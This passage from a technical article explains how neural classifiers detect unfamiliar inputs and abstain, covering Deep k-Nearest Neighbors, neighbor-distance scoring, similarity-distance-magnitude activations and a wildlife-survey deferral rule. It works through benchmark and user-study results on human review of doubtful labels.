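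A neighbor vote has the same weakness. The ten stored cases nearest to $h = 10$ are all dogs, so the vote is unanimous. The Nadaraya-Watson head has it too, despite its good calibration on some small datasets, because dividing by the total weight removes the information that every weight was tiny. A system that should abstain on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs has to check whether the neighbors disagree, which is a sign of ambiguity, and whether they are far away, which is a sign of unfamiliarity.

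### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel look for disagreement throughout the network, not just at the end. Their reasoning is that when a network mislabels an input, some layer must have moved it away from the right class. The neighbors in earlier layers may therefore still have the right label. Their method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, leaves the network's weights alone and works as follows:

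1. Store every training case's representation at each layer, along with its label.
2. For a new input, find the $k$ nearest stored cases at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel use 75.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbors, across all layers, that have a different label.
4. Make the same count for a set of held-out cases, using their true labels. This shows how much disagreement is normal.
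5. For each possible label, find the share of held-out cases with at least as much disagreement as the new input.
6. Return the label with the largest share.

In symbols, if $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbors' labels at layer $\lambda$ and $A$ is the list of held-out counts, then

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big|\qquad\qquad p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

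The method reports two scores with its label. Credibility is the largest $p_j$ and measures how well the training data support the chosen label. Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest $p_j$ and measures how poorly the training data support the second-best label.

Take the five neighbors labeled A, A, B, B, B once more, with only one layer for simplicity. Three neighbors disagree with A and two disagree with B. Suppose that 100 held-out cases gave these counts:

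| Neighbors that disagree with the true label | Held-out cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |

Six held-out cases had two or more disagreeing neighbors, so $p_B = 0.06$. Two of them had three or more, so $p_A = 0.02$. The method returns B with a confidence of 0.98 and a credibility of 0.06. The high confidence means only that A has even less support than B, so a reviewer who saw just the 0.98 would trust the decision far too much.

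Credibility also makes it easy to limit how often the system abstains on familiar inputs. If the threshold is 0.10, the system should abstain on at most about 10% of them, because only about 10% of their true labels have a $p_j$ below 0.10. The system would abstain in the example at this threshold.

The method barely changes accuracy. On handwritten digits it was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the original network. On house numbers the figures were 90.9% and 90.6%, and on traffic signs 93.6% and 93.4%. Papernot and McDaniel then gave the networks inputs that did not warrant a confident label. The table shows the average scores in percent.

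| Network's task | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 33 | 6 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31 | 9 |
| House numbers | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 52 | 15 |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33 | 18 |

These averages make credibility look somewhat better than it is. Softmax probabilities on familiar images are nearly always above 0.8, but credibility varies widely, so its threshold must be low to avoid rejecting many familiar images. The averages don't show how many unfamiliar inputs would pass that threshold. Credibility also depends only on the neighbors' labels, so an input far from every stored case can still score high if its neighbors happen to agree at every layer.

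Credibility is less dependable when someone is trying to fool the system. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) found that deliberately altered inputs cut the method's accuracy on handwritten digits to about 17% or lower, and that credibility did not reliably flag these inputs.

### Using the distance itself

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ignore the labels and use only distance. They scale every representation to length 1, measure the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training case, and treat the input as unfamiliar if that distance is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones. Using the $k$-th case instead of the first makes the distance less sensitive to a single odd case in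 the memory.

The neighbor-distance score was tested on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with $k = 50$ and five collections of unfamiliar images. It wrongly accepted 29.2% of the unfamiliar images on average, while the softmax probability accepted 57.7%. An older method, Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to each class's average and adjusts for how the class spreads out. It accepted 37.9% on average, but its results varied widely. It accepted fewer images of house numbers than the neighbor-distance score did (9.2% against 28.0%) but many more photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

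Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are unfamiliar. At these rates, the distance score would stop 35 of the 50, and the softmax probability would stop 21. Each would also stop about 48 familiar inputs. More than half of the inputs that the distance score sends to a reviewer would therefore be familiar, which could lead reviewers to assume that its alarms are usually false.

The distance score's performance depends heavily on the encoder. With an encoder trained to pull images of the same class together, the score accepted only 11.1% of the unfamiliar images, but a team that has to keep its existing encoder can't switch to this one. Even with this encoder, the score did much worse when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images. It accepted 38.8% of the images from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other kinds of objects.

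### Current benchmark results

Researchers have published many other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) counts more than 100 papers in six years and says it is still unclear which methods work, because each paper tests them differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extends a common set of tests to large image collections.

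The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a better score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Benchmarks distinguish "near" inputs, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones, which clearly don't. For a network trained on 200 of ImageNet's classes, the best result in Wizwand's *near ood detection*, a table of published results from mid-2026, is 85.3%, from a method called RankOOD. Even this method therefore ranks a near input above a familiar one about 15% of the time. The best result in the companion table, Wizwand's *far ood detection*, is 93.9%, from a method called ASH.

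Some of the leading methods still use neighbors. On a leaderboard for the full ImageNet, *Out Of Distribution Detection On Imagenet 1K 11*, the top entry in late 2025 was Nearest Neighbor Guidance, which uses neighbors to adjust the ordinary classifier's confidence. It reached 97.7% with one network but only 92.5% with a ResNet-50, so the choice of network made a larger difference than most choices of method. The runner-up, which used a third network, reached 97.6%. Plain neighbor distance also led on a few specialized tests in Wizwand's *ood detection*, including one with photographs of pills with manufacturing defects. These tables collect results from papers with different setups, so small differences between entries mean little. A team would learn more by running two or three methods on its own encoder.

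### Combining agreement, distance and the classifier's score

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds all three kinds of evidence into a replacement for softmax. The method trains a small new head on a frozen language model and then computes three quantities:

- **Similarity**, $q$, counts how many of the nearest training cases in a row have the predicted label and were themselves classified correctly. The count stops at the first case that fails.
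- **Distance**, $d$, compares the distance to the nearest training case with the distances typical of held-out cases. It runs from 1 (very close) to 0 (farther than any held-out case).
- **Magnitude**, $z_i$, is the new head's ordinary score for label $i$.

The probability of label $i$ is then

$$\text{SDM}_i=\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}$$

With $q = e - 2$ and $d = 1$, the new formula is the ordinary softmax. If two labels have scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.88 regardless of $q$ and $d$. The new formula gives 0.98 if the eight nearest cases match and the input is close to the training data ($q = 8$, $d = 0.9$). It gives 0.78 if the nearest case has the wrong label ($q = 0$) and $d$ is still 0.9. If the input is farther away than any held-out case ($d = 0$), it gives 0.5, whatever the scores are.

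Schmaltz's system abstains when a prediction has less than a minimum level of support. Schmaltz sets this minimum by raising it on held-out cases until, for every label, at least 95% of the remaining cases get a probability of 0.95 or more. If no minimum achieves this, the system abstains on everything. It also always abstains when $q = 0$. In the A, A, B, B, B example, a prediction of B would have $q = 0$ because the nearest case is an A, so the system would abstain even though B has the most votes.

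Schmaltz used a language model of 3.8 billion parameters to train the new head to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on social media posts. The table shows the percentage of texts that each system decided at a 95% threshold and how often it was right, also as a percentage. The third row shows results for a head that estimates its own uncertainty with Bayesian statistics.

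| Head | Reviews: decided | Reviews: right | Posts: decided | Posts: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head, softmax | 98 | 93 | 96 | 78 |
| New trained head, softmax | 84 | 99 | about 10 | 85 |
| New Bayesian head | 82 | 99 | 7 | 94 |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude | 68 | 99 | 1 or less | 100 |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from training a new head, which cut the share of posts decided from 96% to about 10% even with an ordinary softmax. The new formula, which uses similarity and distance, then removed most of the remaining mistakes but left nearly all of the 4,750 posts for people to handle. The 100% figure is based on a few dozen posts at most. With a larger language model, the formula decided about 2% of the posts and was right 95% of the time. The Bayesian head decided about 12% and was right 96% of the time, although only 79% of its "negative"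 labels were correct.

A system may also abstain more often on some kinds of input than on others. In a second task, the smaller model judged whether 245 short statements were true. The system decided 12% of them, all correctly, but every statement it decided was true. A content filter that behaved this way might send every comment from one group to a slow manual queue, so a team should check how both errors and waits for human review are distributed across groups.

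The main limitation for oversight is that the new head's weighted sum chooses the label, and the stored cases only raise or lower the probability. A reviewer can see why the system abstained, but not why it preferred "positive" to "negative". *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) applies the same approach to checking a language model's answers, using the two labels "correct" and "incorrect" and training cases that can come from many different tasks.

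### Resolve, clear or defer

A neighbor vote can also include the abstention rule directly. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) does this for wildlife surveys, in which automatic cameras and aircraft produce far more pictures than ecologists can check. A detector marks every region that might show an animal. Experts label some of these regions, which become the stored cases for sorting the rest. No model needs any training.

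The system compares each region with its $k$ nearest stored cases and takes one of three actions:

- **Resolve.** It names the species if more than two-thirds of the $k$ neighbors agree on it and the region is similar enough to at least one stored example of that species.
- **Clear.** If it can't name a species, it discards the region as background when more than two-thirds of the neighbors are background. For this vote it uses a different frozen encoder.
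- **Defer.** It leaves everything else for an expert.

With five neighbors, a species needs four votes, so the A, A, B, B, B case goes to an expert. The similarity requirement covers cases where the neighbors all agree but are too distant. For each stored example of a species, the system finds the most similar other example of that species, and the lowest of these similarities becomes the minimum for that species. Suppose three stored deer have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to one another. Their best matches are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so the minimum is 0.8. A region whose closest deer has a similarity of 0.75 can't get the label "deer", even if all its neighbors are deer.

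Potlapally and colleagues measured the effect of deferring by forcing the system to decide the cases it had set aside. The table shows the results, as percentages, for two collections of camera pictures after experts had labeled up to 800 regions.

| Collection | Cases for experts | Wrong automatic decisions | Cases for experts, no deferring | Wrong automatic decisions, no deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
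| ENA24 (21 species) | 20.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| LoTE-Animal (11 species) | 19.6 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 18.5 |

By these figures, the system would have got about 59% of the deferred cases wrong in the first collection and 55% in the second, so the rule does pick out cases that need a person. But it also misses many errors, since 7% to 11% of the remaining automatic decisions are wrong.

The new method's main advantage over a plain neighbor vote that uses the same stored cases and a confidence threshold is that it decides more cases. On ENA24, the neighbor vote left 33.0% of cases to experts, while the new method left 20.3%. But when the neighbor vote did name a species, it was slightly more reliable, scoring 0.97 on a measure that gives each species equal weight, compared with 0.94 for the new method.

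Under this rule, the system can never name a species that has fewer stored examples than the required number of votes. Pictures of that species go to experts unless the system mistakes them for another species or for background. Expert review seems right for a survey, where a rare animal is worth a look, but the experts would not see the misidentified pictures. The system would probably do worse in practice than in the tests, because Potlapally and colleagues simulated the experts with existing labels, so their experts never made a mistake or disagreed. They also tested the system on fixed collections, and a new site could have animals and backgrounds that the stored cases don't cover.

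### Does abstaining need a new head?

A team that only wants to add abstention can keep the old head. Sun, Ming and colleagues run their distance check alongside an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy on familiar images stays at 94.2%. The team still has to store representations, but it avoids the loss of one to three points of accuracy that a neighbor vote often causes. As with a monitoring probe, the old head still makes every decision when the system doesn't abstain.

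Replacing the head with a neighbor vote does make the whole process easier to follow, because the same ten cases show why the system chose a label, how close the vote was and whether the memory held anything similar. A reviewer can check a rule such as "decide only if eight of ten neighbors agree and the tenth is within a distance of 0.3" by reading a log. With the old head, the reviewer could use the same log to understand the abstentions but not the decisions. An affected person could also contest an abstention rule with clear numbers.

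The evidence so far does not show that a neighbor vote works better with human reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a human-AI team from their user study. The computer accepts its label when its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise, a person accepts or rejects it. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of labels that the team handles correctly, by accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones. In the last column, the computer rejects every low-confidence label without asking anyone.

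| Images and head | Left to the computer | Computer's accuracy on these | People's accuracy on the rest | Team accuracy | Accuracy without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, softmax head | 88.5 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| Objects, neighbors | 86.3 | 89.4 | 73.4 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Birds, softmax head | 92.2 | 89.9 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Birds, neighbors | 91.2 | 90.1 | 50.9 | 86.7 | 87.4 |

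The team with the softmax head did better on both sets of images, even though the neighbor vote was slightly more accurate on the cases it kept. The difference came from people, who judged the neighbor vote's doubtful labels much less accurately. The example pictures may have made them too trusting, or the neighbor vote's mistakes may have been harder to spot. On birds, the neighbor system did worse with people judging its doubtful labels than it would have by rejecting them all.

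The estimates probably overstate how useful people would be. Half of all the labels in the study were wrong, which raised the share of wrong labels among the softmax head's low-confidence labels for objects to about 90%, compared with about 63% in the full image collection. Someone who rejected all of those low-confidence labels would have scored 90%, better than the 84.6% that people achieved. The gain of 2.5 points from adding people to the softmax head is therefore uncertain. The comparison between the two heads is somewhat more reliable, because the researchers chose the images for both in the same way.

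People in this study also saw the computer's low-confidence label and pictures that supported it. A system that abstains doesn't have to show either. A team could have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the neighbors. Any test of this approach should use real low-confidence cases, with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions.
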